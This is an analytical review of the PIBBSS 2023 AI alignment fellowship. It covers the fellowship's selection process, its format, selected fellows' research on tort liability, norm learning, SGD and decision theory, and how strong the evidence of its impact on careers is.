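# The PIBBSS organisers' retrospective on their 2023 AI alignment fellowship

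## What was the PIBBSS fellowship, and how did the 2023 round work?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is an organisation that tries to bring researchers from other fields into that work. Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded it in 2021, according to a later PIBBSS fundraising page. It has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, but its fellowship keeps the old name. Fellows are typically finishing a PhD or holding a postdoc in a field such as neuroscience or philosophy. They spend about three months on an alignment project, usually guided by a mentor who already works in alignment. The first round ran in 2022 and the second from June to September 2023. The programme is still running, and PIBBSS (2026) advertised a round in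 Cape Town for November 2026 to February 2027.

Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran the second round of the fellowship, published a review of it in February 2024. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) is written for readers who want to judge the impact of this fellowship or others like it, and for those planning to run something similar. Ammann directed PIBBSS until spring 2024, and Nešić had led its operations since autumn 2022. They posted the review on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears, and a second copy on the Effective Altruism Forum (Nora and Dusan, 2024). Both copies condense a longer internal report from September 2023, so outside readers see only what the organisers chose to share.

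### Why bring in other sciences?

Several fields already study intelligent behaviour. Neuroscientists study it in brains, evolutionary biologists ask how selection produces it, and legal and political theorists look at what happens when many intelligent agents have to live under common rules. Nora and Dusan believe that fields like these have insights and methods, some perhaps critical, that would help reduce the risks of AI. They also knew of no other programme that specifically offered people from such fields a way into technical AI safety research. These two beliefs are the core of the fellowship's theory of change, its account of how its activities are meant to lead to its goal.

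The fellowship is meant to work through a research project that a fellow and a mentor share. The fellow knows one natural or social system deeply but little about alignment, and the mentor has the reverse. Together they may produce a result that neither would have reached alone. The fellow also learns enough about AI risk to decide whether to stay in the field, and the mentor gains a collaborator from outside the usual circle. In its review of the first round, PIBBSS argued that focusing on research output is a healthy way to bring about career changes as a side effect. Before that round, the organisers had taken seriously the worry that people from such varied fields would be less likely to commit to alignment long term.

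For example, alignment researchers often compare the training of a neural network with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success yet produced humans who want many other things. The comparison may be instructive, but selection acts on a varied population over generations, while the usual training method adjusts the parameters of one network step by step to reduce a measured error. Judging how far the comparison holds takes both people, one who knows evolutionary theory well enough to say which of its results depend on populations and one who knows what would matter for an AI system. PIBBSS acknowledged the danger of false analogies and was sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake. It wanted a specific reason for each transfer of ideas.

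The claim that nobody else was doing this is harder to assess, because Nora and Dusan make it only to the best of their knowledge and do not compare programmes. Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, gives it some support. In a comment on PIBBSS's fundraising page, he wrote that MATS selected people to fit the preferences of established mentors rather than for their original research ideas, and he credited PIBBSS with a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. Kidd was giving PIBBSS $25,000 at the time, so he was well disposed towards it, but he also helped to run the obvious alternative and thought the two programmes served different purposes.

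### The problems of the first round

The 2022 round had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. In its review of that round, PIBBSS named four shortcomings and separately described the difficulties of its less experienced fellows. These five problems are the best guide to why the 2023 round took the form it did, although the organisers did not report a remedy for every one.

They put written output first. The organisers thought fellows had made research progress in 2022 but had written up too little of it for others to read by the end of the summer. When a reader of the review asked why it did not link to the research, the organisers replied that many projects were unpublished: some were continuing, some manuscripts were with academic venues, and in other cases people wanted further checks or had concerns about hazardous information. Some projects had mainly informed a mentor's own research and might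 never lead to a publication. These are respectable reasons, but they left outsiders with little to evaluate. In response, Nora and Dusan introduced three written project reports per fellow and a closing symposium in 2023, and paid more attention to output throughout.

Academic careers caused part of the output problem. A doctoral student or postdoc has to satisfy a supervisor or a hiring committee as well as the fellowship, and PIBBSS saw this affect how much time fellows gave to the programme, which topics they chose and what kind of text they aimed to write. It suspected that academic incentives had pushed the cohort towards papers, which take longer to finish than forum posts and so delay criticism from other researchers. For 2023 it planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting commitments and to encourage them to release intermediate work. The project reports and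 the symposium fit the plan to release work earlier. Nora and Dusan do not say whether they screened applicants for competing commitments. They recruited people with more research experience, many of them presumably well into academic careers, which may well have made the conflict worse.

Some of the 2022 fellows worked on prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with present machine-learning methods, and these projects had the most trouble. PIBBSS attributed this to the lack of a shared language between the fellows' fields and machine learning. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and rational decisions are, an alignment researcher and a decision theorist ask much the same kind of question in much the same vocabulary. But an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning must first work out which concepts in the two fields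 correspond. The prosaic projects that did make progress tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

PIBBSS therefore planned to add teaching on machine-learning algorithms and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. It also planned to improve its teaching on information theory and reinforcement learning, give prosaic projects more help, and put more weight on prior exposure when choosing fellows for them. Nora and Dusan do not report any of these steps for 2023. They mention reading groups on the main issues in AI risk and talks introducing lines of safety research, but no machine-learning course. One fellow they quote valued a project of experiments on a language model because it made learning new skills concrete. Transferring methods was still difficult for another, who had learned that those from computational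 neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one and that some might be of no use in interpretability.

Fellows with little research experience had struggled in 2022 and would have benefited from more structure. PIBBSS therefore became less inclined to accept people without graduate-level experience or its equivalent, though it did not make this a strict rule. Consistent with this, Nora and Dusan report that the 2023 fellows had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. The project reports also gave structure to fellows who needed it.

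The last shortcoming was weak reach into the theoretical social sciences, such as legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology. PIBBSS called this a missed opportunity but left it out of its list of main improvements for 2023, and Nora and Dusan describe no special outreach. The problem seems to have persisted in the second round. The cohort included an assistant professor of law, but most of the fellows' work still concerned natural and biological systems. The organisers say they had gained more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory, though they still think social systems have lessons to offer.

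### How PIBBSS chose the fellows

PIBBSS (2023) set an application deadline of 5 February 2023 and offered two online information sessions in late January. In a publicity text updated on 31 January, PIBBSS (2023) invited applications from researchers who study complex and intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems, in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. It promised 10 to 12 weeks of work under an experienced alignment researcher and announced a partnership with the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. The list of fields was open-ended, but it did not name law, economics or political theory, where the organisers had found their reach weakest.

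Outside collaborators helped evaluate the applications and build software for managing them. The organisers accepted 18 people. Nora and Dusan regard the rise in average research experience as a particularly promising sign, but they do not define research experience or give the averages behind it. A few very senior fellows could raise the average substantially in a group of 18, but they say the typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student, a postdoc or someone of equivalent standing, which suggests that the change went beyond one or two people.

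It is unknown how selective the round was. Nora and Dusan give no number of applicants, acceptance rate or scoring criteria. These are also missing from the call, the publicity text and the public note in which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy announced $239,000 for a PIBBSS summer fellowship for academics. In the same comment on PIBBSS's fundraising page, Kidd wrote that he had not examined how the organisation selects applicants. He was not entirely confident in the process, given how hard MATS had found the same task, and strongly encouraged PIBBSS to publish it and ask for feedback. Another commenter there, Gavin Leech, said he had volunteered on the admissions team in the past but did not describe how it worked.

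The call for the Cape Town round gives more detail. PIBBSS (2026) asks applicants for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional samples of work. Up to three stages of interviews follow, in which applicants discuss their interests, develop a project proposal and find a mentor. The call still gives no acceptance rate, and the 2023 round may have worked differently.

Without the applicant figures, it is hard to tell how much the programme contributed to the fellows' later success. If the 18 were chosen from 600 applicants, a good part of that success might reflect who they already were. With only 60 applicants, the programme could more plausibly be responsible, though it would still help to know how the rejected applicants fared. The missing figures also make it unclear whether the extra three years of experience came from stricter selection, a stronger pool of applicants,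 or both.

### From reading group to symposium

Before the official start, fellows joined reading groups that TJ had developed to bring newcomers up to speed on AI risk. The 2022 version had lasted six weeks. In mid-June, all the fellows attended an opening retreat with some of the mentors and other AI safety researchers from the organisers' network. It was one of two retreats, each lasting about four or five days.

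Nora and Dusan do not list the sessions at the 2023 retreats, but the opening retreat may have been similar to the previous year's, which PIBBSS described. The 2022 retreat included an introduction to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It also included lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, and discussions of how to reason about AI systems that do not yet exist and how to tell a sound analogy from a misleading one.

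For the first half of the summer, the fellows worked remotely, with support from their mentors, occasional meetings with the organisers, comments on drafts and a series of talks by researchers in the field. For the second half, they all moved to Prague for six weeks, where Nora and Dusan provided accommodation and space in a shared office called FixedPoint. This was the largest change in format from 2022, when a stay in Prague had been optional. Nora and Dusan believe the residency contributed significantly to the fellows' research, understanding and motivation. One fellow reported doing most of the writing of a paper of more than 70 pages during those weeks, and a mentor who came for one week thought a longer visit would have been even better. These comments make the belief plausible, but the residency's effect can't be separated from those of the project reports and a more experienced intake,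 which arrived in the same year.

Each fellow submitted a project report at the start, in the middle and at the end. The reports covered the research goal, the plan, the progress so far and the project's theory of change, meaning the steps by which a result would make AI safer. They also included a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and works out the likely causes. A fellow who has to write this down in June may discover early that the question is too large, or that a good answer would not help anybody. The middle report lets the organisers step in while there is still time. The final report addresses the output problem of 2022 by leaving a written record even when a paper is a long way off. Nora and Dusan credit the reports with increasing the amount and quality of readable research by the end of the summer, though they list one of the 18 fellows as submitting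 no written work.

The programme ended in mid-September with a closing retreat and the symposium talks. In its invitation, PIBBSS (2023) scheduled the symposium online over four evenings, from 19 to 22 September, starting at 18:00 Prague time so that people on the American west coast could join in the morning. Each speaker had 30 minutes, including questions. After three or four talks, the speakers moved into separate breakout rooms, where listeners could continue the discussion for up to an hour. Three fellows were not among the 15 speakers on the announced schedule. PIBBSS planned to record most of the talks and post them on YouTube where it had permission.

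About 170 unique visitors attended the talks, which Nora and Dusan considered a good turnout. One link admitted people to all four evenings, and they could choose which talks to attend, so the figure counts everyone who came at least once. The audience for any single talk may have been much smaller. Even so, an evening of questions from alignment researchers was probably worthwhile for a fellow from a field such as army-ant research.

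Organising the fellowship took roughly 1.5 full-time staff, split between two people, plus the outside help with applications and reading groups. The budget is less clear. Austin Chen, who approved PIBBSS's later fundraising project on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, found in a quick search that PIBBSS had received about $240,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2023, which matches the amount of the Open Philanthropy grant. That is a little over $13,000 for each of the 18 fellows. PIBBSS's fundraising page later estimated that one additional fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. The figures are from different years, but the grant probably did not pay for the whole round.

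### Eighteen fellows and eleven mentors

Most of the 11 mentors worked with one fellow, and some worked with two. A few fellows had no mentor. Nora and Dusan do not say exactly how many, but their figures narrow the range.

The organisers' wording suggests that between two and five of the 18 fellows worked without a mentor, or from a ninth to a little over a quarter of the cohort, though they didn't publish a figure. "Most" of the 11 mentors had one fellow and "some" had two, which probably means that between two and five mentors had two. Assuming that no fellow had more than one mentor, the mentors covered 13 to 16 fellows. If any fellow had two mentors, the number without one would be higher.

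PIBBSS offered some places without mentors as a deliberate experiment. It had considered running part of the programme this way after the first round, mainly because mentors are scarce in the field. If every fellow needs a mentor, the number of willing mentors limits the size of the cohort, however many good applicants there are. PIBBSS thought that help from the organisers, other fellows and junior AI researchers might replace some of a mentor's time, but it also expected the format to be hard to do well.

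The bar was therefore higher for these places. The organisers had to be excited about the proposed research direction, and they also wanted enough evidence that the applicant could work independently. Nora and Dusan judge that the arrangement essentially worked and that it partly relieves the shortage. They do not identify the unmentored fellows or compare their results with those of the others, so readers cannot check this judgement. "Partly" seems right, because the fellowship exists to attract people such as newcomers who know a great deal about brains and nothing about alignment, and they are likely to need a mentor most.

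## What research did the 2023 fellows produce, and what became of it?

Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the 2023 research than the 2022 research. They end the retrospective with a list of all 18 projects, which the table sorts by theme.

| Theme | Fellow | Listed project and output |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and decision theory | Aysja Johnson | Why agents might favour concepts that cost less energy to use; questions about life and agency |
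| Agency and decision theory | Brady Pelkey | Comparison of causal models of agency with less formal accounts of intentional action |
| Agency and decision theory | Cecilia Wood | Formal model of agents that can change their own goals or decision procedures |
| Agency and decision theory | George Deane | AI systems that regard themselves as having intentions (with Howdle); self-deception in AI |
| Agency and decision theory | Giles Howdle | The joint project with Deane; research notes on theories of agency |
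| Agency and decision theory | Martín Soto | Algorithm for logically updateless decisions |
| Agency and decision theory | Urte Laukaityte | Role of memory in how artificial systems deal with the future |
| Interpretability and learning theory | Eleni Angelou | Overview of problems in studying language model behaviour |
| Interpretability and learning theory | Guillaume Corlouer | Simulations of a standard training method on singular models |
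| Interpretability and learning theory | Nischal Mainali | Geometric methods from neuroscience, applied to language models |
| Groups of language models | Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier | Several projects on multi-agent risks and model evaluations, with an overview |
| Groups of language models | Matthew Lutz | Experiments on new abilities in groups of models, informed by army ants |
| Groups of language models | Sambita Modak | Experiments on evolving text and interacting models; review of evolution in biology and AI |
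| Norms and law | Gabriel Weil | Paper on tort liability for catastrophic AI risk, listed as published |
| Norms and law | Ninell Oldenburg | Model of agents that infer a population's rules |
| Misuse and deception | Erin Cooper | Project on manipulation and trust; no written work |
| Misuse and deception | Sammy Martin | Overview of AI misuse; six strategies for governing advanced AI |
| Misuse and deception | Tom Ringstrom | Mathematical model of deceptive planning |

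Cooper, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Modak are the only fellows missing from the symposium schedule that PIBBSS announced. Two of them had done technical or experimental work, so their absence does not mean they produced no results. Some of the fellows' experiments are now dated. Modak used base versions of GPT-3, and Angelou tested how easily prompts could steer base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Those experiments are now useful mainly for their questions and methods.

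Six of the summaries draw on biology, neuroscience or cognitive science, while only Weil's and Oldenburg's start from law or social norms. Much of the list falls outside both the natural and the social sciences. Soto, Wood, Corlouer and Ringstrom did mathematics, and others did philosophy or worked directly on language models.

The fellows' output is easier to assess for 2023 than for 2022, because anyone can go through the 2023 list and disagree with the organisers about it. There is no comparable list for 2022, so it is unclear whether the research itself improved. Only Weil's entry was labelled "published" in February 2024, five months after the programme ended. One of the organisers' highlights is a mentor's 20% estimate that a fellow would clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment, but this forecast gives little evidence of what the fellow had produced by September.

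Four of the projects left enough of a trail to judge them individually.

### Making AI developers pay for near misses

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it, so the prospect of paying damages should make AI developers careful. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that American law is not set up for the worst risks, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay compensation. Weil writes in a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the 80-page article took about six months, so the three-month fellowship could have covered only part of the work.

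Current law also has trouble with smaller accidents. A plaintiff has to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. Weil would apply strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.

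Strict liability does nothing about a disaster that bankrupts the developer or kills the plaintiffs. Weil proposes addressing this gap with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a harm small enough to compensate but related to a much larger one, the court would also make the developer pay for having risked the larger harm.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer could never pay damages on that scale and so has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose the system also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss with the same underlying cause. If a court awards $10 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer faces an expected cost of $10 million. A safety measure that costs $5 million and removes both risks is then worth buying.

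The approach works less well when near misses are rare. At a chance of one in 100,000, the same incentive would require $1 trillion in damages, which would bankrupt almost any company. A commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* worried that the scheme would deter only small incidents, and Weil agreed that it would work poorly where the people in charge expect few warning shots. As a partial remedy, he proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase, so that even a developer that underrates the risk would have to persuade an insurer to cover it.

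A developer might also suppress near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a filter that catches only the small accidents saves the developer $10 million in expected damages but leaves the one-in-a-million risk unchanged. Weil accepts that this could happen, and he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small harm also tends to reduce the large risk. That condition seems right, but a court would have to estimate how much the large risk falls, which nobody can yet measure well.

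There are also considerable legal obstacles, because American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore expects this part to need legislation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the core policy problem directly. They disagree less about whether developers should pay than about whether a regulator could address that problem better.

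Weil kept working on the idea. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) is a long podcast interview about the paper. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by Weil in February 2026. The proposal still combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages at that point, and Weil was regularly consulting with legislators. This is well short of changing the law, but the project had continued for more than two years after the fellowship and reached people outside alignment research.

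### Agents that learn rules by watching

Ninell Oldenburg asked how an artificial agent could work out a society's unwritten rules. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a simulated world with apple fields and a river. Apples regrow faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so picking too many apples or neglecting to clean the river leaves fewer apples for everyone. Agents try to collect apples, but they also receive an internal penalty whenever they break a rule they believe in.

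A newcomer assumes that the others follow one shared set of rules. For each candidate rule, it compares what the others do with what they would probably do if the rule held. A violation makes the rule less likely. If an agent walks past apples on someone else's land, a rule against taking them becomes more likely, because a purely selfish agent would have picked them.

In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The agents followed five rules out of 68 candidates, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real.

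Some of these were near-duplicates of one another, and others came from misreading the agents' behaviour. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was then forbidden. It also made the reverse mistake of doubting a real rule. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples but often failed to catch up with them, and the learner's average confidence in this rule reached only 0.4. In both cases, the learner treated what agents did as evidence about the rules without accounting for whether they could have done anything else.

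Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error methods need. The difference is impressive, but the comparison isn't quite even, because their learner starts with the list of 68 candidates and a reasonably accurate model of its world, and it needs more computation at each step.

They also found that with all five rules in force, agents collected more apples in total and far fewer fields dried out. In a population of six, where novices replaced agents that died, the ban on overpicking persisted even when agents lived only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role faded even when they lived 600. A novice cleaner had just one other cleaner to watch, and agents chose again every ten steps which rules to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through. In a final test, three learners who began without any rules converged on a shared set, but many of those rules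 served no purpose.

None of the agents could punish another. They complied because the designers had given them a motive to, which Oldenburg and Tan defend by arguing that designers can often make machines want to comply. This is a large assumption for alignment, where much of the problem is making a capable system reliably want what its designers intend. The model is more convincing as an account of how a willing agent could learn what people expect of it.

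The paper appeared in May 2024 at AAMAS, an academic conference on autonomous agents. It came with source code and an acknowledgement that the fellowship had partly funded the work. Norms and law was the cohort's smallest theme, but both of its projects led to a publication.

### Does training settle where the theory predicts?

Guillaume Corlouer tested whether statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training neural networks. The theory describes Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and revise these probabilities as data arrive. SGD instead adjusts a single setting step by step, using a small random batch of data each time.

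A simple example shows what "singular" means. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are its parameters, and the right output is always zero. The loss, which measures the model's error, is then (ab)². It is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Where the lines cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction, which makes the crossing the most degenerate point, or singularity.

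This flatness makes many more settings nearly perfect. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of settings give (ab)² a loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, a² + b². As the threshold shrinks towards zero, the bowl's share shrinks in proportion to it, while the share for (ab)² shrinks only about as fast as the square root of the threshold, with a logarithmic correction from the crossing. The exponent, 1 for the bowl and ½ for (ab)², is called the learning coefficient, and a lower one means a broader minimum.

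With enough data, a Bayesian learner puts nearly all its probability on the most degenerate of the equally good minima. Such minima also generalise better to new data. If SGD favoured them too, the theory might help explain what neural networks learn.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer's June 2024 write-up, tests this on losses with one or two parameters. In one dimension, Corlouer started 10,000 runs on a loss with a sharp minimum and a flatter one. With a high enough learning rate, almost all the runs in the sharp minimum soon jumped to the flatter one, as the theory would suggest. When both minima were degenerate, runs that began near the less degenerate one never left it.

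A barrier separated those two minima, so it is not very surprising that runs got stuck. The two-dimensional tests are more informative because they had no barrier. The loss was zero along a whole line, and one point on it was more degenerate than the rest. With the loss (x² + y²)²x², runs moved along the line towards that point but had not reached it after 5,000 steps. When Corlouer changed the final x² to x⁴, the runs stopped at the line and stayed as far from the point as before, while the Bayesian probabilities kept concentrating there.

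The toy case helps explain the difference. On the line a = 0, random errors in each batch still push a slightly away from zero. The loss then slopes towards b = 0, and the run zigzags to the crossing. If the model instead multiplies its input by (ab)², the push is proportional to a and disappears on the line, so the run stops there. Corlouer showed that, for the whole class of models in the study, the noise in SGD also vanishes along the degenerate directions near a minimum.

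Corlouer acknowledges that specialists already knew SGD and Bayesian learning differ. The project added concrete cases and a mechanism for the difference. But its models were tiny, and training usually stops before large language models settle in a minimum.

Later work has partly reconnected the two kinds of learning. In *Almost Bayesian*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Hennick and De Baerdemacker showed that with reasonable settings, the long-run behaviour of SGD around a minimum resembles a Bayesian distribution modified to account for how accessible each region is. This fits Corlouer's stuck runs at least loosely, since a very flat region has little effect on a run that cannot reach it. The general question is still open. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect practical training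 methods to prefer singular solutions, and *Math for AI safety*, a September 2026 survey, lists the link to gradient descent as a central open question.

### Deciding as if one had not done the calculation

Among their highlights, Nora and Dusan mention work that led to "significant results in updateless decision theory". The obvious candidate is Martín Soto's project.

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. In the usual example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

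Soto wanted an algorithm that would do the same with logical facts, which an agent learns by calculating. In this version, the coin is replaced by the question of whether the millionth digit of π is even. A logically updateless agent should be able to compute the digit and still follow the plan it would have made beforehand. But making a good plan also takes calculation, so the agent learns some of the facts it should have set aside before it can commit to one. If it commits without thinking first, it may commit to something terrible.

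*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had already identified this problem as one of the two. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed running one briefly to choose a plan for using the conclusions of a longer run. This handles several of the standard cases, but the post describes it as unlikely to give the insight of a real solution. It also leaves open how long the brief run should be.

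According to the project summary in the retrospective, Soto looked for an algorithm with certain "hand-wavily defined" properties. The resulting algorithm had many of them but lacked some important ones, which Nora and Dusan do not name. They add that Soto mapped which of the desired properties conflict and drew general conclusions about updateless theories.

"Significant results" is a generous description of Soto's work. The retrospective states no theorem showing that two attractive properties cannot coexist, though such a proof may be as valuable as an algorithm because it saves others from looking for the impossible. Soto's website lists the work, written with Abram Demski and Alex Appel, as a technical report and working paper.

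Soto returned to the subject in two LessWrong posts in February 2024. A commenter on the more popular one, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, objected that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn, and that it is what keeps an agent from being harmed by information. The objection is right about the coin case, where the agent sees tails and pays anyway. It is less clear how updatelessness helps an agent that has to calculate before it can tell which plan it would have chosen.

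Others kept working on the theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied several versions of it while investigating when agents preserve their own properties over time. *UDT1.01*, a series of LessWrong posts, offers another algorithm for agents with limited computing power, but only as a current best attempt, so the problem Soto's algorithm addressed still seems open.

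The most definite decision theory result in the retrospective appears in a comment by an anonymous mentor, who credits a fellow with proving that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, a reflectively stable agent would not choose to change how it makes decisions, and a dynamically consistent one sticks to its earlier plans. Cecilia Wood's symposium talk was about self-modification and reflective stability, so the theorem is probably Wood's. If the organisers also had that proof in mind, their praise has a firmer basis than the summary of Soto's project gives it.

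## How strong is the evidence that fellows and mentors benefited?

At the end of the 2023 round, Nora and Dusan surveyed fellows and mentors. They report that fellows were satisfied and had made useful connections, and that mentors found the fellowship a good use of their time and felt strongly that it should run again. They don't publish any scores or say how many people answered. They quote 11 anonymous comments that they selected, four from fellows and seven from mentors, so at least 14 fellows and four mentors go unquoted.

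### What fellows and mentors said

The most concrete comment came from a fellow who had done research with five people and engineering with two whom they would not otherwise have worked with. They counted about ten actual or potential collaborators in total, and roughly 30 new people they would feel comfortable asking about research. Another fellow said they had learned what full-time alignment research is like, found a research community and become more confident about working in the field. A third valued the encouragement to contribute immediately and the access to people who could comment on the details and overall value of the work.

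Fellows know whom they worked with and can reasonably guess whether they would have met those people anyway, but the quoted fellows may be unusual. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reviewed a round of MATS held that same summer, with 60 scholars and 15 mentors. They asked scholars, before and after the main research phase, how many alignment professionals they would feel comfortable approaching for advice. The median increase was 4.5. The two questions differ, and PIBBSS fellows may have started with fewer contacts in the field, but 30 was probably well above the average for PIBBSS too.

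One mentor wrote that the project had gone almost as well as they could have hoped, with "very little effort from me in terms of guidance", and that the fellow had sent pages of useful mathematical and philosophical insights every week. Another spent most meetings hearing the fellow's findings, encouraging them to continue and offering resources and contacts. Other mentors valued exposure to unusual backgrounds or working with someone outside their own institution. One was glad to have two smart people to discuss ideas with, because almost nobody at the mentor's university worked on alignment.

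These comments are fairly good evidence that some mentors benefited, since those mentors got useful research for little of their time, but weaker evidence that the fellows did. A fellow who needed hardly any guidance might have done equally good work elsewhere, so the praise may reflect whom PIBBSS picked more than what the programme did for them. PIBBSS can still take some credit for introducing people who might never have met.

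### Where four of the fellows went

Nora and Dusan were pleasantly surprised by how committed fellows remained to working on AI risk. They believe the 2023 round did better than the 2022 round at bringing people into AI safety work who would not have entered it without the programme. They cite fellows who published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined another programme such as Astra, joined an AI safety organisation such as Apart or the Transformative Futures Institute, or became PIBBSS research affiliates. They also highlight an assistant professor of law, evidently Gabriel Weil, who moved into AI alignment.

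None of these examples comes with a count, and one busy fellow could account for several of them. PIBBSS also awards the affiliateships itself. Its call for affiliates offered an initial six months with possible extensions, so an affiliateship shows that the organisers thought a fellow worth supporting for longer, but it is less informative than a job offer from another organisation.

Public professional pages show that at least three of the 18 fellows (Weil, Martín Soto and Eleni Angelou) were working on AI safety in 2025 or 2026. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier is probably a fourth, though his profile is undated. This is a minimum rather than a retention rate, because it doesn't cover the other 14 fellows.

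Weil is the most convincing case. The Berkman Klein Center's *Gabriel Weil* says he is an associate professor at Touro University's law school and a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and that his earlier policy work was on climate change. Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* adds that he began teaching "Law and AI" and received an Open Philanthropy grant for his research on AI governance. Weil credits the fellowship with giving him his start in AI safety, according to an unofficial copy of Principles of Intelligence's home page, *Connecting scientists*.

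In 2024, Nora announced in *New Executive Team & Board* that Weil was joining the PIBBSS board, and he was still on it in 2026. This is a sign of lasting commitment, but it also gives him an interest in PIBBSS's reputation, so his testimonial is not disinterested. The tie matters less for the rest of the evidence, because his paper and his post at the Institute for Law & AI are public, and he joined the board after the retrospective came out.

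Soto's career is harder to credit to PIBBSS because he had already entered the field when the fellowship began. *Martín Soto CV* lists a place at MATS from winter 2022 to spring 2023, just before the fellowship, and a research post at the Center on Long-Term Risk from October 2023, just after it. He spent the summer of the fellowship working on decision theory with Abram Demski. By April 2025, he was advising on safety protocols at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025).

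Hoelscher-Obermaier also had a connection to Apart Research before the fellowship. Mentoring Club's *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier* describes him as a co-director of Apart, which runs hackathons and a fellowship in AI safety. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) lists Apart as an affiliation in May 2023, the month before the PIBBSS fellowship began, and its first experiments came from an Apart hackathon. The organisers may have had someone else in mind when they wrote that fellows had joined Apart. If they meant Hoelscher-Obermaier, the fellowship did not create his connection to Apart, though it may have deepened it.

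Angelou's move into AI may or may not be evidence that the fellowship helped her, because she does not say when it began. Her earlier work was in the philosophy of science, so the move fits the kind of transition PIBBSS hopes for. In *Eleni Angelou*, she describes a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, from January to April 2026 and a job as research manager at MATS from May. She is also a PhD candidate in philosophy, and CUNY Academic Commons' *Eleni Angelou* lists her as teaching an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence.

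### Would they have moved anyway?

PIBBSS picked promising people who were already interested enough in alignment to apply, so some of them would probably have entered the field without the fellowship. Crediting the fellowship with a fellow's move into alignment requires knowing what that person would have done if rejected, and the retrospective has no comparison group to help estimate this.

Suppose that 12 of the 18 fellows were working in AI safety two years later. If nine of 18 similar applicants without a place were too, the fellowship would have brought about three more people into the field, rather than 12. This estimate would be shaky, because with groups of 18 a gap of three could easily be due to chance. PIBBSS would have to combine data from several rounds to learn much.

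PIBBSS would also have to choose the comparison group carefully. The average rejected applicant was presumably a weaker candidate than the average fellow, so comparing the two groups would overstate the programme's benefits. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better comparison. The best might be people whom PIBBSS wanted but could not match with a mentor, since their rejection had less to do with their own promise. Many researchers have public profiles, so PIBBSS could look up what these applicants did next without relying on them to answer a survey.

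A later follow-up of the fellows alone would help to show whether their moves into the field lasted. In the five months before the retrospective appeared, a fellow could have started another short programme or finished a paper, but could hardly have established a career. Rocket and colleagues thought it too early to evaluate career benefits in their own review, and planned a separate report on alumni 6 to 12 months after their time at MATS. Without a comparison group, though, such a follow-up would still let each programme count someone like Soto as its own success.

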